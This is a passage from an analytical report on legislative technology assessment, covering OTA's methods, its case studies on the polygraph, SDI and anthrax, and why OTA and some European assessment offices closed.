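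OTA's own staff had conceded much of this in a 1993 self-study. They accepted that complete objectivity was virtually impossible, quoted an outside expert who said that analysts make normative choices at every step, and urged colleagues to be explicit about those choices. A contribution to the R Street Institute's *Winter 2020 Forum* (2020) argued that an office can state its value judgements openly and remain nonpartisan, and that doing so would be consistent with OTA's tradition. Sclove's case for disclosing value judgements is therefore strong. His case for lay panels is weaker, because the example about neighbours relies on hindsight and does not show that ordinary citizens would have foreseen the problem.

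### A Danish consensus conference on genetically engineered animals, 1992

Sclove wanted technology assessment offices to add citizens' panels to expert analysis. His main model was the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology pioneered in the late 1980s. The Board held one on genetically engineered animals in 1992.

The Board first appointed a steering committee, which might include an academic, an industrial researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group. It sought volunteers by advertising in newspapers or writing to a random sample of 2,000 people. From the 100 to 200 who replied, it chose a lay panel of about 15 who roughly reflected the Danish population and had no special knowledge of the subject or stake in it. Representatives of organised groups could sit on the steering committee or testify as experts, but could not join the panel.

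The panel spent two preparatory weekends discussing a background paper and drawing up questions, with the help of a neutral facilitator. The Board then chose experts to answer the questions, including specialists in ethics and social science.

The conference lasted four days and took place in the Danish Parliament building, where journalists, members of parliament and the public could attend. On the first day, each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second day, the panel cross-examined the experts, then spent the rest of that day and all of the third writing its report without them, including any points on which its members could not agree. On the last day, the experts could correct factual errors but not comment on the conclusions, and the panel presented the report to the press.

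The 1992 panel neither approved nor rejected genetic engineering as a whole. It feared that patenting animals would encourage people to treat them purely as objects, which could eventually affect how people treated one another. It also worried that altered animals released into the wild could displace other species or pass on unwanted characteristics. But it saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping genetically engineered cows in fenced fields, and it supported freezing animal sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity. A cost-benefit analyst could in principle have included the risk to wild species, but would have found it very hard to put a price on the objection to treating animals as objects.

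The 1992 conference may have influenced industry. According to Sclove, the Danish biotechnology company Novo Nordisk reconsidered its research strategy in the early 1990s after a consensus conference condemned designing animals to withstand industrial farming but endorsed genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. He does not date that conference, though the subject and period fit. He credits conferences in the late 1980s with clearer effects on legislation, saying they influenced parliament to limit employers' and insurers' use of genetic screening and to exclude genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme.

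Fifteen volunteers are too few to show what a country thinks, and people who answer such an invitation are probably more interested in public affairs than most. The panel also depends on the background paper and the experts the organisers choose. Its report gives reasons without weighting them, so a committee cannot tell whether the panel would have changed its mind if an option had cost half as much.

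Deliberative mapping combines citizens' panels with multi-criteria mapping to make the weights visible. Citizens and specialists appraise the same options and meet to question each other. In a project described in the STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes*, each group of citizens met six times in addition to a joint workshop, and the whole process took a year and a half. Many OTA studies took as long, but Sclove puts most participatory methods at between two and twelve months.

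### Very unlikely but catastrophic harms

None of these methods deals easily with a harm that is very unlikely but catastrophic. A cost-benefit analyst multiplies the loss by its probability. If a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and helps prevent a $10 trillion disaster, it breaks even when it reduces the annual probability of the disaster by one in 10,000. A reduction of one in 1,000 would give a net benefit of $9 billion a year, and one in 100,000 a net cost of $900 million. If such a disaster has never happened, experts may not be able to tell which of these reductions is closest to the truth. The break-even figure is still useful because a committee can ask experts whether they think the true reduction is larger or smaller, and why.

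Ordinary discounting gives little help. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* includes 1 per cent in the discount rate for catastrophic risk, roughly the chance that some disaster will wipe out a project's benefits. That alone reduces a benefit of $100 in fifty years to about $61. But because officials apply the same percentage to every project, they account for the risk that a catastrophe poses to a project without considering whether the project itself might change that risk.

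In a multi-criteria analysis, a good score on one criterion can make up for a very bad one on another, so an option with a small chance of killing millions of people could win because it was cheap. Multi-criteria mapping partly addresses this by letting participants declare a principle that rules out any option violating it, however well that option scores on everything else. Stirling and Coburn compare this to the order of words in a dictionary, where a word beginning with A comes before one beginning with B whatever letters follow.

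A participant who declares no such principle may leave the catastrophe out altogether. If asked how extreme the pessimistic scores should be, interviewers are told to limit them to what the participant considers "reasonably likely", which excludes a very unlikely disaster. A rule against any chance of catastrophe could exclude every option, including doing nothing. Participants therefore have to choose how much risk they will tolerate, and somebody must still estimate which options exceed that level.

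In an options table, an assessor can describe a possible catastrophe separately from ordinary costs and benefits, along with the evidence for it and the cost of making it less likely. This prevents a low price from offsetting the risk, but legislators may give a remote possibility far too much attention or none. Citizens can help decide which risks are acceptable and for what purpose, though they can't estimate probabilities any better than experts can. The Danish panel of 1992 worried much more about altered animals in the wild than about altered cows kept behind a fence. Legislators can likewise ask whether anyone could contain or reverse the damage, even when experts disagree about how likely it is.

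## What the reports changed

A committee can receive a careful comparison of its options and still do what it had already planned. To judge whether an assessment office is worth its cost, legislators need to know what its reports changed. OTA's supporters and critics both made confident claims about this, but much of the evidence shows only that people read, liked or cited the reports.

### Four kinds of influence

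An assessment can help change the law, help stop a proposal, alter a debate, or give other people information they use years later.

| Kind of influence | What to look for | Why it is hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A changed law | Provisions that match the assessors' findings | Other witnesses may have given the same advice, or sponsors may have drafted the bill first |
| A changed debate | Opponents who start using the same figures, or a government that redefines its goal | Press coverage and outside events can have the same effect |
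| A proposal stopped | Members who cite the findings when they vote against it | Most proposals fail anyway, and powerful opponents may already have been winning |
| Later use by others | Citations by committees, agencies or journalists | People often cite a report to support a decision they have already made |

A report's effect is hard to measure because nobody can see what Congress would have done without it. Even a report that changes no votes may have some value. The New Republic, in an article calling for OTA's return, argues that the taggants study let Congress reject the mandate without having to rely on the manufacturers' claims. This benefit would not appear in a count of laws.

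Checking dates can at least rule out some claims of influence. CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from a group that wants the office restored, credits a February 1989 OTA report on aircraft collision warning systems with an update to Public Law 100-223. The law's number shows it came from the 100th Congress, which ended in January 1989. The report could therefore have influenced a later amendment, but not the original law. The fact sheet also links a 1994 OTA study of the Kuwait oil fires to a 1998 veterans' bill, without showing that its drafters relied on the study.

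### The polygraph, 1983–1988

A polygraph records physical signs such as pulse and breathing while someone answers questions. In 1983 the Reagan administration moved to use polygraphs more widely to investigate leaks of classified information, and Congress asked OTA whether they worked. OTA concluded that a polygraph could register stress but could not reliably show whether it came from lying or some other anxiety. An honest official afraid of losing his job might therefore fail the test.

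Congress imposed a moratorium on the expansion while it considered the evidence. A few years later it used OTA's findings again when it debated whether to let private employers test their staff. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally forbids them to do so.

The polygraph study has perhaps the strongest claim of any of OTA's better-known studies to have influenced a law. Congress asked OTA about a specific technical claim and then acted in line with the answer. But members must already have had doubts about the polygraph, or they would not have asked. The Act also exempts government employers, although the study arose from a dispute about government employees. If reliability alone had decided the matter, Congress would have had little reason to leave those employees unprotected. OTA's findings probably gave members a good argument for restricting the tests, while politics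 and national security determined whom the law would protect.

### Missile defence, 1984–1988

#### Carter's background paper

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research that would eventually remove the threat of nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as "Star Wars". OTA expected Congress to ask about the programme and commissioned a paper from Ashton Carter, a physicist and former OTA employee who later became Secretary of Defense. Senators Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, and Larry Pressler, a Republican, both members of the Foreign Relations Committee, asked OTA to publish the paper before a hearing in April 1984.

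*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter 1984) examined lasers, particle beams and other weapons that might destroy missiles soon after launch. At that stage a single hit could stop as many as ten warheads, but the defenders would have very little time. America's MX missile burned for about three minutes. Studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile of about the same size could burn out in less than one minute with a 25 per cent smaller payload. The Soviet Union could also attack the defending satellites, or use bombers and cruise missiles instead.

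Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it. He thought a partial defence might still protect American missile silos, for example, and that older kinds of interceptor might be enough for such modest goals. He said that whether to build one was controversial, because experts disagreed about nuclear strategy as well as technology.

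#### The charge of bias and the outside review

The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons, OTA's director, sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers. They were Charles Townes, a physicist whose work led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former Pentagon official and another future Secretary of Defense. All three praised the paper and told Gibbons by telephone not to withdraw it.

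In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Warner (1984) dismissed all three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence, but gave evidence only about Townes, who had publicly opposed SDI. A better objection, which Warner overlooked, is that Kent had contributed to the work he was reviewing. Carter had thanked him in the paper for help with the research. Gibbons would have been in a stronger position if he had chosen reviewers whom the Pentagon also accepted. Still, Kent and Perry had spent much of their careers in defence, so their support is hard to attribute to hostility towards the military.

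Warner also accused OTA of bypassing its own controls. The paper cost $29,700, just below the $30,000 that the director could spend without the board's approval. Board members received it the day before Pressler released it, instead of the usual three or more days, and never formally reviewed it. Many commentators then took it for OTA's official verdict. The preface explained that a background paper was not a full assessment, but Gibbons blurred the distinction by reading long passages from the paper at the hearing.

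OTA was also accused of publishing secrets. An Army official had warned Carter that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, but OTA did not ask those offices to clear it. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican on OTA's board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. Carter maintained that he could explain the subject adequately without secrets because it depended mainly on well-known physics.

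Warner's evidence of political bias was weaker than his complaints about procedure. He pointed to Carter's association with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, and calculated that critics outnumbered supporters by about four to one on the panel for OTA's next study. That ratio means little unless we know how opinion was divided among people qualified to judge. If most of them doubted that a near-perfect shield was possible, most members of a representative panel would have doubted it too. But an office that relies on trust from both parties has good reason to include more experts with the minority view than their numbers would justify.

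#### The full assessments of 1985 and 1988

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published its full assessment in 1985, at the request of the House Armed Services and Senate Foreign Relations committees. OTA's advisers included a vice-president of the defence contractor Martin Marietta, a retired Air Force general and the former arms negotiator Gerard Smith. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on 'Star Wars'*, OTA warned that defences could encourage both superpowers to build more missiles, unless each was convinced that it could not afford to overcome the other's defences.

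Congress ordered the next study by law, so this time nobody could say that OTA had chosen the subject. Congress also asked OTA to include the software that would run the system. The panel included executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, and a scientist who took over as SDI's chief scientist before the report came out.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) dealt with the first set of defences that SDI's managers hoped to deploy in the 1990s. OTA thought these might destroy anything from a few attacking Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them. It was particularly worried about software. Telephone networks had become dependable only after engineers corrected them during years of ordinary use, but a missile defence would first be fully used in a nuclear war. OTA judged that the system had a significant probability of "catastrophic failure", which it defined as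 losing at least 90 per cent of its performance. SDI officials replied that they could test the software adequately, and that the armed forces had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship defence system without complete tests.

OTA delivered a classified version in August 1987, but negotiations with the Pentagon over secrecy delayed the public version until May 1988. The Pentagon still refused to release three chapters on how an enemy might defeat or attack the system. OTA published only their main conclusions, so readers could not examine the analysis behind some of its most important judgements. The CIA had also turned down a request for information on missile defence, according to an internal CIA memorandum, *Requests from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for Briefing and Publications*. The 1972 Act required executive agencies to help OTA, but evidently they did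 not always do so.

Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, complained in 1988 that OTA was "obsessed" with proving SDI wrong and that its work on the subject was "pernicious and distorted". The Congressional Research Service also quotes Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, who replied in 2016 that it had been clear to OTA that the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so".

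#### Effects on the debate and the programme

OTA's findings reached the public, though not always accurately. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that OTA had concluded the system would probably fail the first time it was needed. OTA had written only that the probability of such a failure was "large enough to take seriously", which could be well below one half. The newspaper used the same finding to argue about the programme's cost in *Catastrophic Failure*. This coverage is evidence that OTA contributed to the debate, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

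By 1987, SDI's stated aims were more modest. Its managers denied ever having sought a leakproof shield and described the first phase as a way to make the results of a Soviet attack harder to predict. Criticism from OTA and others may have encouraged this change, but the lack of any weapon that could do more may have as well. The government was still spending about $4 billion a year on missile defence research in 1988. The Clinton administration ended SDI after ten years and $30 billion, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026). By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, so OTA's studies cannot explain the decision by themselves.

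#### How the technical judgement has held up

Carter's main conclusion still looks right more than forty years later. In 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, known as Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a broadly similar system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. That system would not be an "impenetrable shield" or fully stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that its 7,800 orbiting interceptors could engage only ten targets at once.

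General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, objects that the budget office did not estimate the cost of the system he is building. But MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that he has said he does not know whether he can intercept missiles soon after launch affordably on a large scale. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) rejects the project on technical and financial grounds.

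Carter was also right to leave the question of limited defences open. The United States has had a ground-based system since 2004. It has 44 interceptors, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, and even a moderately large attack would overwhelm them. OTA's warning about software remains untested because nobody built the system it examined.

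Carter was right, but that does not answer every complaint about OTA, because an unbalanced panel can still reach a correct conclusion. The later evidence does count heavily against Helms's claim that the work was distorted, at least on the central technical question. But it came decades too late to help OTA, which in the 1980s could point only to the quality of its procedures.

### The anthrax attacks, 2001

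In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to politicians and news organisations, killing five people and infecting 17. At a congressional hearing that November, lawmakers wanted to know how dangerous a larger attack might be, and cited a 1993 OTA report, *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. OTA estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax, released over Washington in the right weather, could kill up to three million people. It also explained how governments could monitor and control the production of such weapons.

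Lawmakers turned to the report eight years after it was published and six years after OTA closed. They needed reliable background quickly, and the report was still useful because it explained the basic science. A forecast about a particular product would probably have become outdated much sooner.

There is less evidence that the report changed what Congress did. OTA had written about the spread of weapons between countries and about large releases, whereas the attacker used a few envelopes. Lawmakers could learn from the report how bad an attack might be, but not how to protect a mail room. They also had no OTA staff to ask how a small attack by mail differed from the ones in the report.

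### Surveys and counts of use

Two studies from the early 1990s suggest that OTA had a good reputation in Congress. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half of those who answered called OTA very useful and none called it "not useful". In a 1993 study, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two Washington think tanks, concluded that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. The New Republic reports both results without describing the studies' methods.

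The survey result is hard to interpret without knowing how many people received the questionnaire, how many replied and whether they had used OTA's work. If none of 20 regular users chose "not useful", that would mean much less than if none of 500 randomly chosen aides did. The question was also about OTA in general, so an aide could call the office very useful because its staff explained things well on the telephone, even if no report had affected a vote.

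The 1993 finding is about trust. An office needs trust to have much influence, but a member may trust a report and still vote with the party. OTA's good reputation also didn't protect it for long, since Congress stopped funding it two years later.

The Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA's) own figures mostly measure activity. Its final annual report reprinted a speech by Amo Houghton, the last chairman of its board, who said that OTA served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year. At its busiest, its staff testified more than once a week. The government's printing office sold 48,000 copies of OTA's reports in 1980. According to Houghton, a single study of climate change helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. This suggests wide use, but he did not say how many of the bills members amended, passed or dropped because of the study.

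Houghton also said that supporters and opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement had both cited OTA's work, as had both sides in a dispute over Oregon's Medicaid programme. Citations by both sides are better evidence of trust than praise from one, although each side may have picked out only the passages it liked. Senator Kennedy claimed that OTA had saved the government many times its cost by steering it away from unwise spending. He gave no calculation, and any estimate would depend on what Congress would otherwise have spent.

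A more informative survey would ask about particular decisions. Researchers could interview committee staff when a study begins, after the report and after the vote, asking each time which options they favour and why. They could then compare the answers with drafts of the bill. This approach would rely less on people's memories and general goodwill towards the office, though it would not prove that the report caused a change.

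### Evaluations of European offices

Figures on how many legislators use the reports of European offices are hard to find. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) compares offices in eight countries and regions, with one project from each as a case study. It draws on interviews, archives, websites and expert judgement. These sources are good for tracing how a report reached politicians, but they do not show what share of a parliament's members read it or changed their minds.

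The case studies also show why a single measure would be unfair. German TAB studied the effects of a prolonged power failure, discussed the draft with members of parliament and presented the results at a public committee meeting. The Dutch Rathenau Institute, whose task includes informing the public, turned its work on the global trade in human tissue and other biological material into a book and a television documentary. Counting parliamentary citations would suit German TAB much better, while counting viewers would suit the Rathenau Institute much better.

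Ganzevles and van Est argue that these offices work between parliament, government, science and society, and need credibility with all four. This is a reasonable description, but it makes failure harder to detect, because an office that parliament ignores can point to its influence elsewhere. The project also shares a weakness with OTA's 1993 self-study, because the institutes in it were largely describing themselves. Legislators who pay for an office should therefore decide in advance which audience matters most and collect figures on that audience.

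### Reports that had little effect

Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, told the office in 1979 that colleagues accused it of producing mediocre studies, most of which ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust". He was repeating complaints and gave no count of unused reports. It is also hard to prove that everyone ignored a report, because a member may have read it and disagreed, or used it without saying so.

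OTA reissued its 1975 study of tanker safety and oil spill prevention in 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and caused a huge spill. The report was evidently still relevant after fifteen years, which suggests that the government and the industry had left some of the problems unsolved. But Congress had not ignored the subject, since it had passed a tanker safety law in 1978.

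Carter's paper on missile defence is a clearer case of advice that a government did not follow. The Reagan administration read the paper, demanded its withdrawal, and went on spending billions of dollars on SDI. Congress could have refused the money, but many members supported the research for reasons that did not require a perfect shield, such as guarding against a Soviet breakthrough or gaining an advantage in arms negotiations. Carter had addressed both of these arguments.

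## Why some offices were closed

Congress stopped paying for OTA in 1995, two years after two Washington think tanks found that members of both parties considered it highly credible. In Europe, the Flemish parliament decided in 2011 to close its technology assessment institute, and the Danish Board of Technology lost its public funding at about the same time. The American case is the best documented, because members of Congress argued about it in public for months and voted on it several times.

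### The promise to cut Congress first

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 on a programme called the Contract with America, which promised smaller government. Kunkle saw the plan to abolish OTA as part of that larger agenda. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties.

By March 1995, Republican leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative budget, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. Senator Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of that budget, said he intended to end OTA's funding. Closing OTA, which cost about $22 million a year, would supply roughly a ninth of the cut. In June, Mack's House counterpart, Ron Packard of California, brought a bill to the floor that gave OTA no funding.

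One purpose of Packard's bill was openly symbolic. Congress's own budget was only about 0.12 per cent of federal spending, but in his prepared remarks in the Congressional Record (1995), Packard called the occasion important "in a symbolic sense". He argued that Congress could more easily demand sacrifices from everyone else if it cut its own budget first. The bill also reflected a one-third cut in House committee staff, reduced GAO's budget by 15 per cent, and stopped paying for constituents' copies of the Congressional Record.

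OTA's board was formally incomplete by then. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House never appointed its six members in the new Congress, so the senators already serving made up the official board until the office closed. Some representatives continued to act as members anyway. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, acted as chairman, and Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, and George Brown, a California Democrat, spoke in the June debate as members of the board. The House's leaders may have seen no point in filling seats at an office they meant to close.

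### The votes of June to September 1995

Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on Packard's subcommittee, proposed giving OTA $18.6 million. Houghton proposed a cheaper plan, which would add $15 million to the budget of the Congressional Research Service, move OTA there, and take about $16.6 million from the rest of the Library of Congress, to which the Service belongs. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, told the House that the plan would cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs and about a third of its budget but keep its function.

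Packard replied that the Library would lose 306 staff and a quarter of its cataloguing. Fazio thought negotiators could repair that damage later, because the bill was $26 million below its spending limit. That margin was larger than OTA's entire budget, so the House could have kept OTA at full size without breaking the limit, although it would have saved less than its leaders wanted.

| Date | Chamber | Question | Result |
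|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | House | Replace Fazio's proposal with Houghton's | Yes, 228 to 201 |
| 21 June | House | Add Houghton's proposal to the bill | No, 213 to 214 |
| 22 June | House | The same question again | Yes, 220 to 204 |
| 20 July | Senate | Set aside a similar rescue | Yes, 54 to 45 |
| 6 September | House | Accept the final bill, without OTA | Yes, 305 to 101 |

When OTA lost by a single vote, Democrats complained that Republican leaders had ignored two Democrats who were still trying to vote. After a furious argument, the leaders agreed to cancel the result, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). OTA won the next day when the House passed Houghton's amendment, even though Packard warned members that the Speaker strongly opposed it, as the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows. Robert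 Walker, who chaired the House science committee, voted against it. The Congressional Research Service's history of OTA mistakenly says that the amendment did not pass, when in fact OTA lost at a later stage.

In the Senate, Ernest Hollings and five colleagues from both parties also proposed to spend $15 million on OTA. According to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995), the Librarian of Congress would have worked out how to merge OTA, GAO and the Government Printing Office by 2002. Their amendment would have taken $7 million from GAO, and Mack objected that GAO was already giving up $68 million that year. The Senate set the amendment aside.

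According to Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*, negotiators from the two chambers agreed on 27 July to end OTA. Members of the House could then only accept or reject the whole bill. Houghton, Hyde and Oxley were among the 305 who voted for it on 6 September (Congressional Record, 1995). OTA closed on 29 September, as Houghton had told the House the day before (*In Memoriam*, 1995).

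Packard counted the closure as a saving of $22 million. The first-year saving was smaller because Congress also had to pay for severance and disposing of property. Packard gave two figures for these costs in one speech, $3.6 million and $6.1 million.

Congress closed OTA by omitting its funding from an annual spending bill, but left the 1972 Act in force. This was much easier than repealing the Act, which would normally have required a separate bill and a debate in the committees that used OTA's work.

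### Duplication

Packard mainly argued that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. The Congressional Research Service had a science division, GAO had scientific staff, and Congress could also turn to universities or the National Academy of Sciences. But in the debate on OTA he named no report that another agency had also produced, and he called OTA's service "invaluable". Mack did give an example, an OTA report on estimates of national health spending, but he complained in the Congressional Record (1995) that it had little to do with technology. That was an argument for a narrower OTA, and it did not show that anyone else had done the same work.

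Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, answered the charge in the Congressional Record (1995) for 11 July. He wrote that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, that the Congressional Research Service was busy answering members' requests, and that the Congressional Budget Office dealt with budgets. He described a 1991 OTA study of adolescent health, which he had been among the first to request. The study, a review of scientific evidence rather than an audit, found very little evidence that federal programmes to prevent drug abuse, delinquency, AIDS and pregnancy were working, and suggested how to target the money better.

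Inouye also pointed out that the other agencies were likely to face cuts or new duties. He was right about GAO, to which Packard was offering OTA's work. Congress planned to shrink GAO by a quarter over two years, so it was about to lose many of its staff.

Even the Senate Appropriations Committee, which wanted OTA closed, undermined the argument that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. It opposed moving OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service because the two had "quite different" purposes, methods and management, and it thought a merger would substantially harm the Service. Opponents had made the charge of duplication before OTA existed, and many members may have sincerely believed it. But the charge explains the closure poorly, because Congress did not make sure that anyone else could take over the work.

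### Slowness and perceived bias

OTA's slowness was a weakness. According to its 1993 self-study, the average report had taken 26 months. Packard said that some reports had come too late to be of any value. In March 1995, Walker praised some of OTA's long-term studies but criticised the time they took. OTA was already trying to speed up. In September 1994, Oxley had asked it to estimate what it would cost telephone companies to make new equipment accessible to lawful wiretaps. He had preliminary results by June 1995 and expected the final report in July.

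OTA's slowness may have lost it some votes, because a slow office has fewer grateful users. But it was a stronger reason to reform OTA, as Fazio invited the new majority to do, than to abolish it.

The critics' most specific complaint was that OTA never studied the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas. The government lost billions of dollars when it abandoned the project. Packard said that OTA had refused to study it. Hollings replied that the committees had never asked, because their chairmen already supported the project and did not want a study. His answer was incomplete, since the Act also let OTA's board or director start one. If he was right about the chairmen, though, the gap resulted partly from how Congress had designed OTA, because an office that relies on committees for its questions may never examine the projects they like best.

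The quarrel over missile defence had left some Republicans suspicious of OTA's politics. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, says Republicans opposed reviving OTA mainly because they believed it was biased. Democrats had also controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, so most of the House's requests had come from Democratic chairmen, which could have made OTA look partisan even if every report was fair.

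But accusations of bias played little part in Packard's case to the House for closing OTA, and he called its staff "good, solid professionals". Senator Orrin Hatch joined Hollings's attempt to save OTA, although the Utah Republican had asked for an ethics investigation of it during the missile defence dispute. Some members may have privately suspected OTA of bias, which would have made closure easier to accept, but there is little evidence that this was the main motive.

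### A symbolic saving and few committed defenders

The wish for a symbolic saving best fits what the leaders said and did. Packard told the House that its vote would show whether it was serious about "downsizing our own agencies". Small cuts to every agency would have saved the same money, but closing one gave members something they could tell voters about. In February 1995 Houghton had described the mood in Congress as "scorch and burn".

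This explains why the leaders wanted to abolish something, but not why they chose OTA. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA survived for years by staying neutral. Because it served both parties, neither had much reason to destroy it. But neutrality also meant that nobody in Congress depended on OTA to win political battles, so it had few committed defenders when its budget came under attack.

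Peter Blair, the former OTA manager, also writes that its founders wanted reports without recommendations. Members of Congress can use a recommendation they like against their opponents, but a balanced list of options gives both sides the same information.

Contemporaries also noticed OTA's lack of defenders. AIP reported that Congressional Quarterly called OTA "an easy kill" because it had no large constituency to protect it. Sternberg's *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides* reports that even OTA's director, Roger Herdman, was surprised when the House voted to keep it.

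Perhaps the best evidence for Bimber's view comes from the other items that Congress threatened in the same bill. Packard's version would also have ended the Joint Committee on Printing and the Flag Office, which supplies constituents with flags flown over the Capitol. Another member proposed defunding the American Folklife Center, which holds recordings and other records of traditional culture. The final bill kept all three but made buyers pay more for their flags. John Spratt, a South Carolina Democrat, recalled in the debate that he had once voted against the Folklife Center and returned to his office to a call from a constituent who chaired its board. OTA's most frequent readers worked in Congress, and few voters would have made such a call on its behalf.

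The votes also show the limits of Bimber's argument. In the House, 220 representatives defied the Speaker to support OTA, and 45 senators voted against setting aside a proposal to save it. This support was broad but not very strong. Most of the Republicans who had spoken for OTA in June voted in September for the bill that ended it, because saving it would have meant defeating their party's whole package of cuts. A more partisan OTA would have had more committed supporters, but it would also have had opponents, and the Republicans might then have been even more eager to close it.

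### The Flemish parliament's institute

The Flemish parliament in Belgium had its own institute, IST, for about ten years. In November 2010 the parliament's bureau set up a working group of all the democratic parties to evaluate IST and two other bodies attached to parliament, a peace institute and a children's rights office. The Green member walked out in May 2011, arguing that the group was prejudiced and too quick to favour closures. On 24 October the bureau decided to end IST's work by 31 December 2012, according to EPTA.

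The bureau separated IST's research from its advice. It held that a parliament should not fund research that others could do better. This resembled Packard's argument, but the Flemish authorities looked for another organisation to take on the work before they closed IST. In July 2012 the Flemish government moved the research and a significant part of IST's budget to VITO, a technological research organisation. IST's staff had the chance to move too.

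The advice to parliament fared worse than the research. The bureau had suggested a committee of members and scientists, modelled on one in the Catalan parliament, but dropped the idea within months. Some of the research therefore continued outside parliament, at VITO, but no parliamentary committee was there to receive the results. The parliament had given up the part of IST that served it most directly.

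### The Danish Board of Technology

The Danish Board of Technology lost its state funding without a dramatic public vote like those in Washington. In the Board's own account, which EPTA published, members of parliament generally valued its work but had less and less use for it. Over the previous ten years, Danish politics had split into left and right blocs that talked to each other less and asked for fewer independent assessments. Requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen sharply in five years.

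This account comes from the organisation that lost the funding, which may have played down other reasons, such as a government's wish to save money. It is still plausible, because two parties negotiating a compromise can both use a trusted account of the facts, while a majority that can pass its bills alone has less need of one. Bimber's argument concerns an office that both sides liked but neither would defend, whereas in Denmark the demand for neutral advice itself seems to have declined.

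As a foundation, the Board turned increasingly to international work. It had already organised World Wide Views, a series of citizen consultations on global warming and biodiversity held in many countries at once. It also coordinated PACITA, a European project on technology assessment. It planned to build closer relations with individual parliamentary committees in 2013 and 2014, but because it depended on project grants, it could answer a committee's question only if someone funded the work.

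### What the surviving offices had

No single form of organisation explains why other European offices survived. Like the Danish Board, the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands depended on a ministry's money and chose its own subjects, but it continued after the Danish Board's public mandate ended. Congress closed OTA even though its board had equal numbers from both parties, about as much formal balance as a legislature can provide.

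Several of the surviving offices had more members of parliament with a personal stake in them. In France, members sit on OPECST and write its reports, so abolishing it would take away some of their own work. In Germany, all the parliamentary groups help choose TAB's subjects. Britain's POST is small and serves every member. When it published a briefing on anaerobic digestion, which turns organic waste into gas, it matched more than 60 open or planned plants to constituencies and sent the briefing to the members who represented them, who had an obvious reason to read it.

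OTA worked mainly for committees, and ordinary members could not request a study. It was also vulnerable to a sudden change of membership. The Catalan parliament's advisory body told EPTA that it had to introduce itself to new members after every election. Many new Republicans who had campaigned to shrink government entered Congress in 1995, and few of them could have used OTA before they had to vote on it.

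These comparisons are only suggestive. The European offices mostly wrote their own descriptions in EPTA's table, and some may have survived because no new majority ever set out to cut parliament's own budget. Still, an office is probably harder to close when many members use it every year than when its support comes from a few admiring chairmen.

### GAO's work after OTA

The House Appropriations Committee said in 1995 that GAO or the Congressional Research Service should take over any of OTA's functions that Congress had to keep, with help from the National Academy of Sciences, universities and private institutions. For several years nobody did so systematically. Congress briefly asked the National Academies for more studies, then returned to its earlier level of requests.

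GAO set up a small centre for technology and engineering in 2000. After its trial assessment of biometrics, GAO published a second assessment, on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack, in May 2004. It produced 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019, fewer than one a year, while OTA had issued around 50 publications a year. OTA's count includes much shorter documents, but the drop was still very large.

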